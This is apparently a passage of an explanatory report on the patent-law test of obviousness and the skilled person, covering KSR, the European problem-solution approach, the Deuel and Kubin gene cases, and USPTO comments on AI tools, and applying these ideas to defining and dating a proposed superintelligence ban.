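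The Court kept the suggestion test as a helpful insight but objected to using it as a mandatory formula. It also said that courts should explicitly state their reasons for combining earlier designs, so a judge cannot just declare that something is common sense.

### The European test

The European Patent Office (EPO) uses the same hypothetical person in a more structured test, the problem-solution approach. According to the EPO's *Objective assessment of inventive step*, the test is meant to make decisions objective and predictable and to avoid hindsight. The EPO's *Problem-solution approach* divides the test into three stages, which can be applied to Engelgau's pedal.

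The examiner begins by choosing the closest prior art, the single document that offers the most promising starting point. The EPO looks first for a document with a similar purpose or effect, or at least one from the same or a closely related field. The best choice is usually the one that needs the fewest changes to arrive at the invention. Asano's patent is a good candidate because his pedal lacks only the sensor. Rixon's is another because his pedal is both adjustable and electronic.

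The second stage is to define the objective technical problem. Under the EPO's *Formulation of the objective technical problem*, the examiner identifies the features that distinguish the invention from the closest prior art and asks what technical effect they have. A sensor lets Asano's pedal operate a computer-controlled throttle, so the problem is how to make the pedal work with such a throttle. Engelgau's own aim of a smaller, cheaper pedal is not part of the problem, because adding a sensor to Asano's pedal does not achieve it. The EPO also warns against including the solution in the problem, as the examiner would if she asked how to mount a sensor on the fixed pivot.

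Finally, the examiner asks whether the skilled person would have arrived at the invention, rather than whether she could have. An engineer could bolt a sensor to almost any part of a pedal. Under the EPO's *Could-would approach*, the change is obvious only if something in the prior art would have prompted her to make it, expecting some improvement or advantage. An implicit prompt is enough, and a solution that takes several steps is still obvious if each step is obvious. The '936 patent and Smith's advice about fixed parts would probably have led her from Asano's pedal to claim 4. If the examiner started from Rixon's pedal instead, the problem would be the chafing wires, and Smith's advice would again lead towards a fixed pivot.

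The European test, like the Federal Circuit's, therefore requires a motivation, but it would probably have led to the Supreme Court's result. The Federal Circuit went wrong by looking for the motivation too narrowly.

The European method has critics too. *A Review of the “Problem and Solution” Approach to Inventive Step* notes that Article 56 does not mention a problem, and that a badly worded problem can make an inventive solution look obvious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made a more basic objection in a 2008 decision, which is that the examiner chooses the closest prior art after seeing the invention.

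The Unified Patent Court, which hears European patent disputes for a group of EU countries, now uses a test that resembles the German one. Its Court of Appeal set out the test in November 2025, and *Inventive step at the UPC* (Cossu, 2026) describes it. The judges first identify the problem, mainly from the patent application, and then choose one or more realistic starting points. Their skilled person may take routine steps but has "no imagination", which is nearly the opposite of Kennedy's description. Cossu, a patent attorney whose firm sponsored the article, objects that applicants can exaggerate what their inventions achieve, so the new test can also introduce distortion. The wording of Article 56 supports both methods, and a European patent may have to satisfy both.

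### Rigid or flexible

The main argument for a rigid test is predictability. Before building a factory, a company can judge whether a patent is likely to hold up, and different examiners are more likely to reach the same answer. A rigid test also protects inventors from hindsight. Once a judge has seen Engelgau's pedal, combining the earlier designs to make it looks obvious. The test requires a reason to combine them that existed beforehand, so she has to check whether the combination looked obvious at the time. Kennedy agreed that hindsight was a danger, but he thought courts could guard against it without excluding common sense. Researchers have since tested how strongly hindsight affects these judgments.

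The argument for flexibility is that engineers seldom publish what every engineer finds obvious. Kennedy noted that in many fields customers drive design more than scientific literature does. If a challenger must find a written suggestion, patents on the most trivial combinations may be the hardest to challenge, because nobody wrote those combinations down. Haque and colleagues add that the suggestion test burdened examiners with heavy searching and let through patents on basic innovations.

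*KSR* is a weaker argument against structured tests than it first appears. The trial judge had applied the suggestion test and still found the pedal obvious, and by 2006 the Federal Circuit was calling the test "quite flexible". A moderately strict test might have avoided the absurd result. The more freely a judge can rely on common sense, the harder it is to predict how much of it she will attribute to the skilled person.

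### Testing "exceeds" and "most domains"

Congress wrote the skilled person into the patent statute in 1952 without saying how to get from that person's skill to a finding of obviousness. The Supreme Court set out the basic inquiries in 1966 and loosened the suggestion test in 2007. A superintelligence ban that names a human comparator but no test could develop in the same way. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, and their press release says "exceeds", but neither includes a test. The courts, or the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, would have to supply one.

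The Los Angeles Times reports that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* says that the department would oversee the destruction of artificial superintelligence.

A strict reading of "exceeds" might require a system to beat a specified group of people on a published benchmark. Developers could check this in advance, but the test would miss any ability that nobody had measured, much as the suggestion test missed techniques that nobody had written down. A system that negotiated better than any diplomat might not count, because negotiation had no accepted benchmark. A more flexible test would let officials infer the ability from other evidence, such as the system's record in real negotiations, but they would have to guard against hindsight. A mathematician who has just read an AI system's proof may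 think a good colleague would have found it, and so underrate the system.

The difference between "could" and "would" also matters for the "match or exceed" definition, which includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach the banned level. "Could" may well be the better standard for a ban on dangerous capabilities, since waiting to see what people would do with a system might mean acting too late. But that standard needs a test for "easily", and the conditions for "obvious to try" suggest one. A modification would be easy if an ordinary engineer could choose it from a few known options and predict the result. Connecting a model to a search engine would probably qualify, while a long retraining project with an uncertain outcome would not.

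Suppose the department defines "most domains" as at least eleven of twenty listed domains and bans any system that exceeds people in that many. A system far exceeds people in ten, and nobody has a benchmark for the other ten. The system is legal under that count. A court that reasoned as Kennedy did might call the count too rigid and infer from the system's results in the measured domains that it also exceeds people in some of the unmeasured ones. The system would then be illegal, although neither the statute nor the system had changed.

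Flexibility could also help developers. If a court assumed that the human comparator had ordinary creativity, such as the ability to borrow methods from a neighbouring field, the human level would rise and fewer systems would exceed it. Legislators could limit the uncertainty by stating what the human may be assumed to do, and whether a benchmark result is required to prove that a system exceeds people or is only one kind of evidence. The Federal Circuit and the Supreme Court disagreed about much the same question, over whether a challenger had to show a specific suggestion to combine Asano's pedal with a sensor.

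## The date of comparison and the arrival of new tools

An adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor, like Engelgau's, would have been little use in 1980, before cars had computer-controlled throttles, but by 2000 it was a natural next step. A tribunal therefore needs a date before it can decide what the skilled person would have done.

Patent law gives each claim its own date and assesses it against what a skilled person would have known and been able to do on that date. Nothing that engineers learn afterwards counts against the claim, even if the case reaches court fifteen years later. For a claim with a later date, the skilled person knows the newer literature and has the newer equipment, so the standard can rise as the field advances.

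### From the invention date to the filing date

Until 2013, American tribunals asked what was obvious when the inventor made the invention. They now ask what was obvious just before the effective filing date, which is usually the day the applicant first filed an application describing the invention. According to the patent office's proposed regulations, reproduced by Justia (2012), the new rule applies to claims with an effective filing date on or after 16 March 2013. The old rule still applies to older patents.

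The change was part of a broader reform, the America Invents Act of 2011. When two people independently made the same invention, American law had favoured the first to invent it, but the Act favours the first inventor to file. The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for 35 U.S.C. 102 and 103* treat the new obviousness date as part of that switch. Under the old system, an applicant could answer a damaging article with a sworn statement that she had made the invention before the article appeared. The examiner then had to assess her evidence, whereas the office already has a record of the filing date. Once the right to a patent no longer depended on the date of invention, there was little reason to keep using that date to judge obviousness.

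The practical effect was fairly small. Examiners already used the filing date as a stand-in for the invention date unless the applicant proved that the invention came earlier, according to *AIA 35 U.S.C. 103* (2022) in the Manual of Patent Examining Procedure (MPEP). The change matters when a field advances between invention and filing. Suppose a chemist makes a compound in March, a rival publishes a better laboratory technique in September, and the chemist files in January. Under the old rule, she could exclude the technique from consideration by proving the March date, but under the new rule the skilled person knows it.

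One patent can involve two skilled persons. Applicants sometimes add a feature in a later application, and under the MPEP's *Effective Filing Date of the Claimed Invention* (2022), examiners determine the effective filing date of each claim separately. They could therefore judge a 2020 claim and a 2023 claim in the same document against different levels of skill.

### Two genes, ten years apart

Two cases about genes show how patent law handled a laboratory technique that had become routine. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. Three DNA letters specify each amino acid, but most amino acids have more than one three-letter code, so knowing the protein is not enough to work out the gene. *A Nail in the Coffin for Gene Patents* (Kwan, 2010) gives the example of a chain of seven leucines. Leucine has six codes, so 6⁷ = 279,936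 different DNA sequences could produce the chain. To find the sequence that a living cell uses, researchers at the time had to clone the gene by searching a "library" of DNA copies made from a tissue.

In 1990, Thomas Deuel and three colleagues applied for a patent on DNA encoding a growth factor, a protein that helps damaged tissue heal. An earlier European application had described the protein and its first 19 amino acids, and a 1982 laboratory manual explained how to use such a partial sequence to make a probe that binds to the matching gene. The patent office's Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences refused the claims in *Ex parte Thomas F. Deuel* (1993). It noted that the applicants had themselves called the cloning method "conventional" and had offered no evidence that anybody would have found it difficult. The board also quoted a 1983 textbook's estimate that finding a gene this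 way would take a few weeks at worst.

The Federal Circuit reversed the refusal in *In re Deuel* (1995), with Judge Lourie writing the opinion. Deuel had claimed molecules rather than a way of finding them, so the court called the existence of a general cloning method "essentially irrelevant" unless the prior art suggested the molecules themselves. The gene could therefore be non-obvious even to a biologist who knew how to find it and had every reason to look for it.

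Marek Kubin and Raymond Goodwin applied in September 2000 to patent DNA for NAIL, a protein on the surface of natural killer cells. A 1997 patent by Valiante and others had already described the same protein under another name, an antibody that recognises it, and a five-step method for using the antibody to find the gene. For laboratory details, it referred to the second edition of the manual that the examiner had cited against Deuel. The board refused Kubin and Goodwin's claims in 2007, and the Federal Circuit agreed in 2009. In *In re Kubin*, Judge Rader (2009) concluded that a skilled person would have had a "resoundingly" reasonable expectation of success.

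### Better technique or a different rule

The board had given two reasons for treating Kubin differently from Deuel. In *Ex parte Marek Z. Kubin and Raymond G. Goodwin*, Administrative Patent Judge Linck (2007) found that the state of the art had "unquestionably advanced significantly" between 1990 and 2000, citing only a 2004 court decision for this. She added that the Supreme Court had cast doubt on *Deuel* in *KSR* by reviving the obvious-to-try argument.

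There was better evidence of an advance. Noonan (2007), a patent lawyer, thought the board was wrong but listed five factual differences between the cases. The most important was the antibody. Researchers can make cells produce the proteins encoded in a library, then use an antibody to pick out the cells it sticks to. Deuel's field had no antibody for his protein, so researchers could not use that method.

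Rader's opinion does not repeat the finding about ten years of progress. He held that *KSR* had discredited *Deuel* insofar as *Deuel* ruled out the obvious-to-try argument, and he refused to ignore the "significant abilities" of ordinary practitioners in an advanced field. Kwan argues that the NAIL claims would probably have survived under *Deuel* because no earlier document disclosed a similar DNA sequence. One can extend her argument by applying each legal rule to each set of facts.

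| | Rule in *Deuel* | Rule in *Kubin*, after *KSR* |
|---|---|---|
| Deuel's gene, filed 1990 | Not obvious, as the court held | Probably obvious |
| Kubin's gene, filed 2000 | Probably not obvious, on Kwan's reading | Obvious, as the court held |

Most of the difference between the two outcomes seems to come from *KSR*, because changing only the rule probably reverses the result, while changing only the facts probably does not. The manual's dates also support this, since the second edition appeared in 1989, a year before Deuel filed. The top right cell is the least certain. In 1993 the board found that a biologist would have had a reasonable expectation of finding Deuel's gene, which is close to the test in *Kubin*. But earlier researchers had believed that the protein occurred only in the brain, while Deuel's team found the DNA in cow uterus and human placenta. With a fuller record, Deuel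 might have shown that the search was harder than the board assumed.

So the cases are a weaker example of improving technique than they first appear. Cloning was arguably ordinary by 1990, and the change was that courts began to count it as part of ordinary skill. The antibody did improve the technique, but mainly by making a likely success more likely.

Noonan also objected that *KSR* requires a finite number of predictable solutions, and that the number of DNA sequences that could encode a protein is enormous. Kwan makes the related point that the board had counted methods instead of molecules. This distinction matters for any powerful tool, because a better search method may reduce the work of finding the right answer to a single routine step without changing the number of possible answers. The tool may then decide the case, but only if obviousness depends on the work instead of the number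 of answers. Counting the work seems more sensible for a test that is supposed to measure what practitioners could do.

Kwan notes that with a complete genome database, a researcher who knows a protein's amino acid sequence can look up the matching DNA sequences. The human genome project made this possible for human genes, so for an application with a later filing date, a skilled person might not need to clone anything.

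### Which tools the skilled person has

As a working rule, the skilled person has the tools that practitioners in the field ordinarily used on the relevant date. An inventor's private or experimental tool does not raise the level of skill assumed.

The authority for this is scattered. One of the most direct statements is in the World Intellectual Property Organization's guidelines, which presume that the skilled person has the normal means for routine experiments. An appeal panel at the USPTO explained that examiners cite earlier documents because they show what skilled people had known and "been able to do" before the filing date, so the test covers ability as well as knowledge. In *Kubin*, the court relied on a commercially available antibody and a well-known manual. Section 103's rule on the manner of invention, which the MPEP's *35 U.S.C. 103; the Graham Factual Inquiries* quotes in its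 older wording, should protect an inventor who used an unusual tool.

In the earlier glue example, ten thousand candidate hardeners were too many for chemists to test by hand. Suppose a company secretly builds a robot that tests all of them in a week, and one works. The company can probably patent the glue, even though the robot made it easy to find. Five years later, suppliers sell the robot and most glue laboratories own one. If a rival then files a claim to another glue found in the same way, an examiner may well call it obvious, provided chemists had good reason to expect that one of the candidates would work. The first patent is unaffected because it is still judged as of its original date.

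The rule is less clear for the years in between. A tribunal might require that most laboratories own the robot, or only that any laboratory could buy one. If a journal has described the robot but nobody sells it, the skilled person is presumed to know the article, though not necessarily to have the robot or the money to build it.

Tools with secret workings are another difficulty. Burk and Lemley describe *Lockwood v. American Airlines* (1997), in which the Federal Circuit counted the airline's computer system against a patent. The system was in public use, although the airline had kept its workings secret. This suggests that a tool can count even if people don't understand how it works. But the court treated the system as an earlier version of the invention, and did not decide whether a skilled person could have used it to invent something else.

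### Reconstructing what people could do

Once the date is fixed, the tribunal knows whose abilities matter but still has to find out what those abilities were. In 2007, the *Daiichi* court decided what an ear specialist would have concluded in April 1988. Articles and patents from 1988 still exist, but nobody can now observe how laboratories worked then. The panel at the USPTO observed that documents are usually indirect evidence of skill, because they are rarely written to explain it.

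Applicants sometimes supply the evidence themselves. Kubin and Goodwin wrote in their application that researchers could recover the DNA by "standard biochemical methods", and they cited the manual. Rader held that they could not then dismiss the manual as irrelevant. Applicants with careful lawyers might avoid describing their methods as standard.

Later knowledge also affects how people read old evidence. A 1993 article by Mathew and others, about the mouse version of NAIL, included a test suggesting that human cells did not use the gene. Noonan thought this would have lowered a biologist's hopes of finding the human gene. The board saw only conflicting data, and Rader thought the article would have made a biologist curious. By then, everyone involved knew that Kubin had found the gene. Mandel, a legal scholar, calls this problem the "curse of knowledge" and argues that people cannot accurately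 judge from the viewpoint of somebody who knows less. The MPEP's *Scope and Content of the Prior Art* (2022) explains that fixing a date is meant to prevent hindsight. Fixing a date keeps later documents out of the case, but judges still know what was discovered later.

### Choosing a date for a superintelligence ban

A ban could compare a system with humans as they are when the law takes effect, when a developer starts training the system, when a regulator evaluates it, or when the developer deploys it. Suppose a law bans any system that scores higher than skilled practitioners on a set of professional tasks. The practitioners may use whatever tools are ordinary at the chosen date, so their score rises as the tools improve. Suppose also that a system scores 72 out of 100 from the end of training onwards.

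| Date of comparison | Practitioners' score | Result for the system | Human level known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment, January 2027 | 60 | Banned | Yes |
| Start of training, January 2029 | 68 | Banned | Yes, if somebody has measured it |
| Evaluation, January 2030 | 74 | Legal | No |
| Deployment, July 2030 | 77 | Legal | No |

The developer can know the human level before it builds anything only if the comparison uses one of the first two dates. It still has to predict how well its own system will do, but it can test the system during training and stop before the score reaches 68. With the later dates, it would have to forecast human progress too. It could be cautious and stay below the human level measured at the start of training, which would be safe as long as that level did not fall. If it aimed for 72 instead, it would be relying on practitioners to improve in time.

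Using the enactment date gives the longest notice, but the standard becomes outdated. By July 2030 the law would still ban a system that scored 61, although practitioners with ordinary software were scoring 77. Congress could update the level, as the bill's sponsors propose for computation, but each update would set a new date of comparison.

The start of training is the better choice if the aim is to give developers notice. Like a filing date, it fixes a level for each system, with later levels for later systems. A rival who starts in January 2030 may therefore legally build the same system that the law bans for the first developer. Patent law accepts that kind of difference between inventors. A ban would also have to define when training starts, since developers often continue training an existing model. If the human level is rising, they would want to call every extension a new start.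 The date of the development plan that the bill requires would be easier to prove than the date of the first training run, much as a filing date is easier to prove than a date of invention.

The rule about tools would also help. Before release, the system under test is a private tool, so the human comparator may not use it. Some months after deployment, the rule would no longer exclude the system, because practitioners might already be using it at work.

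Using the evaluation date has one practical advantage, because the regulator can test practitioners and the system in the same week. To use an earlier date, the regulator would need a record of what practitioners could do then, which it could create by testing them every year with their usual tools and publishing the scores. Developers would then know the practitioners' level before they started training, and a court would not have to reconstruct it from old documents.

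## Whether AI tools have raised the ordinary level of skill since 2023

If the skilled person has whatever tools are ordinary in her field, a patent examiner needs to know whether an ordinary chemist or engineer now uses AI, and for what. The US patent office (USPTO) asked the public about this on 30 April 2024 in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence*. Trade associations, universities, engineers, patent attorneys and academics responded. They disagree less about the principle than about how much difference AI makes and how to prove it.

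### What the Office asked

Six of the fifteen questions were about the skilled person. The Office asked whether the word "person" must mean a human, and how the availability of AI affects the level of skill. It mentioned two of the usual factors, the speed of innovation in a field and the sophistication of its technology. It also asked how examiners should find out which AI tools are in common use, and whether AI changes what is obvious to try or which neighbouring fields are relevant.

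An AI model may have learned from information newer than the filing date, and the Office also asked how that affects the assessment of the skilled person.

The USPTO stressed that it had taken no position and that the request was not guidance for examiners. It had already asked about AI and the skilled person in August 2019, and several views in its October 2020 report on the answers came up again in 2024. Some commenters thought AI was irrelevant because a machine is not a person. Many expected the growing use of AI to affect the standard, and others warned that AI had not yet reached every field.

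In 2023 the Office asked for comments on whether an AI-assisted invention has a human inventor. Some commenters raised obviousness as well, arguing that whatever an AI system contributes should count as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant proves otherwise. Others replied that using AI should not make an invention any more likely to be obvious.

### Where the commenters agree

*Patent Obviousness in the AI Era*, the law firm Baker Botts' summary of the comments from July 2025, describes a "clear divide" over whether AI tools should affect the level of skill. The commenters disagree less than this suggests.

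CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, made one of the firmest arguments for a higher level, saying that AI had already raised the level in some fields and would probably do so in more. It compared AI to computer-aided design, arguing that today's engineers are no more intelligent than those of the eighteenth century, but more is obvious to them because they have better training and tools. CCIA still rejected any general rule, because the effect depends on how people in each field use AI. The Office's request lists CCIA among the commenters who in 2023 wanted AI contributions treated as obvious, so its 2024 position looks milder.

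IEEE-USA (2024), which represents American members of the engineering institute IEEE, described AI as one more tool for search, computation and simulation. It said that if AI speeds up innovation in a field or makes the technology more sophisticated, examiners should take that into account as they would with any other cause. According to Baker Botts, the High Tech Inventors Alliance took a similar view and expected the level of skill to rise generally in fields where AI enhances innovation.

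The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024) are more cautious. The association, whose members include more than 125 companies, accepted that AI "might enhance" the skilled person's abilities but thought examiners could handle this case by case under existing law. It also insisted that an invention is obvious only if it would be obvious to a human mind of ordinary skill and creativity.

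AUTM (2024), an association of people who license and commercialise university research, was even more reluctant. It argued that the bar for changing what the skilled person finds obvious should be high, because people can absorb only so much information. It warned the Office not to create a "superhuman PHOSITA" who would find even breakthroughs obvious. But it also said that a skilled person would be expected to know about any AI tool she could find and access.

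The Innovation Alliance argued that AI should not raise the ordinary level of skill. According to Baker Botts, its reasoning was that the law already presumes the skilled person has access to all the relevant prior art, so AI would add nothing.

Commercial interests probably explain some of these positions. A higher level of ordinary skill makes patents harder to obtain and easier to challenge, and AUTM's members filed more than 160,000 patents for academic inventors between 2013 and 2022. The big technology companies that CCIA represents also own many patents, but they are often sued over patents.

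However, all these commenters except the Innovation Alliance accept that the skilled person may use AI if people in her field ordinarily do, so they cannot consistently say that AI never raises the level of skill. The remaining dispute is over what the tools let her do.

### Why better search may change little

AI's most familiar advantage is finding documents quickly. This matters a great deal to a real engineer, who may never have heard of the article that solves her problem. The Innovation Alliance is right that fast search matters much less for the skilled person, and IEEE-USA agrees that AI does not change what counts as common knowledge.

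But the argument covers only knowledge, and the level of skill also includes what a person can do with a document after reading it. Some AI tools write working code or predict how a molecule will behave. A chemist who has read everything still cannot calculate in her head which of several thousand compounds will dissolve in water. If an ordinary tool can do this, she gains an ability that the presumption of complete knowledge does not include.

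Search may also matter across fields, since the skilled person is presumed to know another field's documents only if they are reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. CCIA argued that AI lowers this barrier by finding connections between apparently unrelated subjects, but it still wanted examiners to give a reason for relying on a document from another field. An AI system for modelling semiconductors might well draw on metallurgy but would be less likely to draw on paint-making.

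The Intellectual Property Owners Association replied that finding a document more easily does not give the skilled person a reason to look for it. That argument is good if she has to decide to search the paint literature, but weaker if she describes her problem to a tool she uses every day and an article about paint appears among the results. The question then is whether she would take the article seriously.

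In CIPA's *The impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence on prior art*, a response that does not represent the institute's formal position, British patent attorneys pointed out that an AI system can search distant fields as readily as near ones, but a human has to review what it finds. She can manage five documents from five fields, but perhaps not a hundred, and she has a limited ability to apply what she learns in one field to another. The attorneys therefore thought the restriction to related fields might survive, although it was one of the few rules they considered worth reviewing now.

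### Trying more options

The obvious-to-try argument from *KSR* depends on how many options there are. AI can add to the list by suggesting options that nobody in the field had considered, or it can reduce a long list to a short one. Only reducing the list clearly helps a challenger show that the invention was obvious to try.

CCIA expected AI to make more things obvious to try by connecting disciplines and suggesting changes, but it conceded that a system could also produce more suggestions than anyone could test. It gave the example of drug discovery, where AI tools may produce many unviable candidates that people then have to eliminate by experiment.

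The other difficulty is reliability. In July 2024, IEEE-USA wrote that large language models "remain untrustworthy" and that a chatbot's answer did not amount to an established line of scientific reasoning. It made an exception for some prediction and simulation systems, which give predictable results. Language models have improved a lot since then, so its verdict on them is out of date. Its distinction between kinds of AI is still useful, because a tribunal has to assess a particular tool doing a particular job.

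Many AI systems also give different answers to the same question. CCIA argued that this does not matter in itself, and compared such a system to a die, whose next roll is unpredictable but always between one and six. If every answer a tool might give would probably work, the skilled person can expect to succeed without knowing which one she will get.

AUTM proposed a stricter test, under which an AI tool could support a reasonable expectation of success if it performed at least as well as the field's "gold standard", meaning the non-AI evidence that practitioners accept as reliable. An unvalidated tool might still be useful to scientists, but using it should not by itself change what counts as predictable. This test would protect inventors from speculation about what AI might have done, but it may exclude tools that make success very likely even though they are often wrong.

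### One drug at two filing dates

In a made-up example, a known drug works well, but the liver breaks it down within an hour. Chemists know three positions on the molecule where a change might slow the breakdown, and twenty chemical groups that fit at each position. That gives 20³ = 8,000 possible compounds, of which 16 are stable enough to be useful. A typical project can afford to make and test 40.

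If the chemist has no way to choose between the compounds, each one has a 0.2 per cent chance of working. Her chance of finding at least one that works in 40 tests is about 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or 8 per cent. Suppose an AI model ranks all 8,000 compounds by predicted stability, and each compound at the top of its list has a 10 per cent chance of working. If she tests the top 40, her chance of finding at least one that works rises to about 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5 per cent.

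As with the glue-testing robot, suppose that such a model is one company's secret in 2020 and routine in most drug-design laboratories by 2026.

| Filing date | How the inventor found the compound | Does the skilled person have the model? | Her chance of success in 40 tests | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | By hand, with luck | No | 8% | Not obvious |
| 2020 | With the private model | No | 8% | Not obvious |
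| 2026 | By hand, with luck | Yes | 98.5% | Obvious |
| 2026 | With an ordinary model | Yes | 98.5% | Obvious |

Whether the inventor used AI makes no difference at either date. The test is whether the skilled person would have found the compound, and by 2026 that person very probably would have. This may seem harsh on the chemist in the third row, who loses her patent because of a tool she didn't use.

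The model in the example is wrong nine times out of ten, so it would probably fail AUTM's test if the gold standard is a laboratory measurement of stability. But the chemist can make 40 attempts, so using the model changes her success from unlikely to almost certain. CCIA's approach describes her position better because it is based on the chance of success instead of the accuracy of each prediction. A validated error rate would still be valuable evidence, since nobody can calculate the chance of success without one.

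A less accurate model would make the case much harder. If only one in a hundred of its suggestions worked, the chance of at least one success in 40 tests would fall to about 33 per cent, and patent law does not state what percentage makes an expectation of success reasonable. A laboratory that could run 200 tests with the same model would have a chance of about 87 per cent.

A European examiner would also ask whether the skilled person would have used the model for this purpose, not just whether she could have. She probably would have if chemists had published good results from using it to predict how quickly the liver breaks down similar drugs. If they had used it only to predict how tightly a drug binds to its target, the examiner would need another reason why she would have used it to predict stability.

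The inventor might argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would recommend. CIPA doubted that this would be enough, because it thought using AI was already an obvious possibility in many situations, even where the results were not fully predictable. The inventor might therefore have to show something more, or limit her claim to the specific details that produced the good result.

### Models that have seen the answer

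A tribunal would learn very little about what a skilled person with AI could have done at the filing date by testing a later AI model. Suppose the chemist filed in March 2026 and the patent office published her application eighteen months later. If a challenger asks an AI model in 2029 for a more stable version of the drug and it immediately suggests her compound, the reason may be that its training data included her application.

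The Intellectual Property Owners Association proposed three conditions to prevent this. The model must have been available to the skilled person before the filing date, its training data must contain nothing later than that date, and it must not have used any later information to produce the answer. The last condition covers models that search the internet while answering.

The training-data condition adds little if the tribunal uses the model exactly as it existed before the filing date, because that model could not have learned from later documents. The condition matters when the tribunal uses an updated version or builds a replica. Tribunals may often have to do one or the other, because companies regularly replace the models they offer online, and the 2026 version may no longer be available in 2029.

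IEEE-USA thought the recency of the data mattered "very much" because it affects how far anyone can rely on the output. It would not let an examiner treat the answer to a new prompt as prior art, since the answer did not exist until the examiner asked. It accepted that such a prompt might be relevant to whether a combination was obvious to try. But prompting a newer model would bring back the hindsight that a fixed date is supposed to exclude.

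CCIA preferred that examiners generally avoid relying on the output of any particular system and instead take into account a general trend towards higher skill. This avoids contaminated experiments, but an applicant would find a trend difficult to contest. She could more easily dispute that a certain model was available in March 2026, or that it would have ranked her compound highly, than that chemists as a group had become somewhat more capable.

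AUTM asked whether the skilled person would have retrained a model on new data if both were public before the filing date but nobody had actually done so. None of these rules answers that question. AUTM initially thought the answer should depend on common practice in the field. If chemists retrain such models every month, it is reasonable to assume that the skilled person would have done so too.

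### Proving that a tool is ordinary

The example assumed that most laboratories used the model by 2026. In a real case, someone would have to prove that, and the commenters proposed different tests.

Law professor Vertinsky (2024) argued that the skilled person should reflect how people in a field actually use AI. She would count only conventional tools used in conventional ways, including those available to the general public. She accepted that this would create a gap between ordinary practitioners and inventors with access to the most advanced models. Such an inventor could patent something that would have been obvious to anyone else with the same model. Vertinsky worried that the companies controlling those models would gain a growing advantage.

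Kahwaji (2024), in *Response to the USPTO Request for Comments*, proposed treating the skilled person as having even sophisticated AI tools to which few people have access, provided the law also required inventors to disclose the AI tools they used. This would stop the owner of a private model from patenting its routine output. But unless the rule applied only to that owner, it would be unfair to a small laboratory, because an examiner would compare the laboratory's inventions with the work of someone using a model it could not obtain.

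| Proposal | AI tools that the skilled person knows or uses |
|---|---|
| Intellectual Property Owners Association | Tools that people in the field could get and frequently used at the filing date |
| Vertinsky | Tools that are conventional in the field, used in conventional ways |
| CIPA | Tools whose use is routine in the field |
| AUTM | Tools that she could find and access |
| Kahwaji | Public tools and exclusive ones, if inventors must disclose what they used |

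AUTM's test is surprisingly generous for an organisation that wanted a high bar. If a research group publishes a model that only ten people ever download, the skilled person would still be expected to know about it. AUTM limited this effect through its validation test and by suggesting that "available" should mean that someone in the relevant field can use the software, so a tool that only a programmer could install would not be available to a surgeon.

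The Intellectual Property Owners Association required frequent use of an AI tool, but it suggested establishing this much as a tribunal establishes that a publication was accessible. That method shows whether interested people could have found the tool, not how many of them used it, so the association's test needs better evidence.

CIPA suggested looking at what people had written about a tool. If a range of academic papers described an AI system for detecting bone fractures in X-rays, this would support a finding that the skilled person was familiar with it. Such papers are easy to date, which is a considerable advantage in a patent case. But researchers write about tools partly because they are new, and may stop mentioning them once everybody uses them. Many papers could therefore reflect specialists' interest in a tool long before ordinary hospitals had it.

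CCIA pointed to two existing programmes through which examiners visit companies and receive training from technical experts. These would help an examiner recognise an unusual claim about a field. But a visit to one company is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, and companies that invite examiners may be more advanced than average. AUTM proposed a public index of AI tools, which would help establish when a tool appeared but not who used it.

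Surveys could measure use directly. Vertinsky cites studies from 2023 and 2024 of how American firms were adopting AI. A firm is the wrong unit here, because a drug company that uses AI only to write advertisements counts as an adopter even if none of its chemists use it. AUTM mentions data suggesting that up to 5 per cent of academic papers contained content generated by programs such as ChatGPT. That figure measures the use of AI in writing papers, not in designing molecules or circuits, and it is more than two years old.

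The biotechnology trade association BIO gave a more relevant description in its comments on the Office's 2024 guidance about inventors. It said that its members used AI for drug discovery, clinical trial design and manufacturing, and that this was "increasingly common, though not ubiquitous". This suggests that the field was changing, but an examiner could not tell from it whether most chemists used a certain kind of model in a certain year.

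A useful survey would ask practitioners in one field which AI tools they had used in the past month, for which tasks, and whether they relied on the results. Researchers would have to repeat it every year, because chemists asked in 2031 could not reliably recall what they did in 2026. Purchase records, training courses and standard laboratory procedures could fill some of the gaps. The inventor's own patent application could also help if it describes an AI step as standard, as Kubin and Goodwin's application did with their laboratory methods.

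Judging by the submissions, AI has probably raised the ordinary level of skill in fields where people rely on it for technical work, most plausibly in programming. CCIA noted in 2024 that AI systems could already write code to solve a problem, which reduces the experimentation a programmer needs. But neither CCIA nor the other commenters measured the change. They mostly explain what should follow if a tool is ordinary, and leave the examiner to determine whether it is.

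A higher level of ordinary skill would not necessarily mean fewer patents. Vertinsky pointed out that inventors also have AI, perhaps better AI than their colleagues, and may use it to make less ordinary inventions. She also thought the right level depends on other patent rules. She suggested that if the law lets somebody claim an invention after adding very little to an AI system's output, examiners might need to compensate by assuming the skilled person has more AI-assisted ability.

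### What the Office's own software assumes

The patent office has been adding generative AI to its examiners' software. The new tool is meant to summarise inventions, match claims to the prior art and analyse whether an application meets several legal requirements, including section 103. Analysing an application under section 103 requires some conception of the skilled person.

Messinger, in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, reports that two officials, Stefanos Karmis and Barry Schindler, addressed this at a public session on AI. They said that in its specifications for developing these models, the USPTO requires a conventional skilled person, not one equipped with a wide-ranging AI tool. They added that the Office was continuing to monitor case law on the subject.

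This is guidance for software developers on what to build, not a ruling on the level of skill, and it leaves open what "conventional" means. Structural engineers have used simulation software for decades, so a conventional engineer presumably has it. The officials ruled out a general AI assistant, but in Messinger's account they did not say whether the skilled person may use a narrow AI tool that everybody in her field uses.

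The choice could still affect results. If the software's draft analysis assumes that a chemist has no stability model, it may treat the 2026 compound as non-obvious, and a busy examiner may accept that. The opposite assumption would also be risky, because a language model asked to describe a skilled person with AI might give that person the model's own abilities. Starting with the conventional assumption is sensible if the examiner can correct it with evidence about the field.

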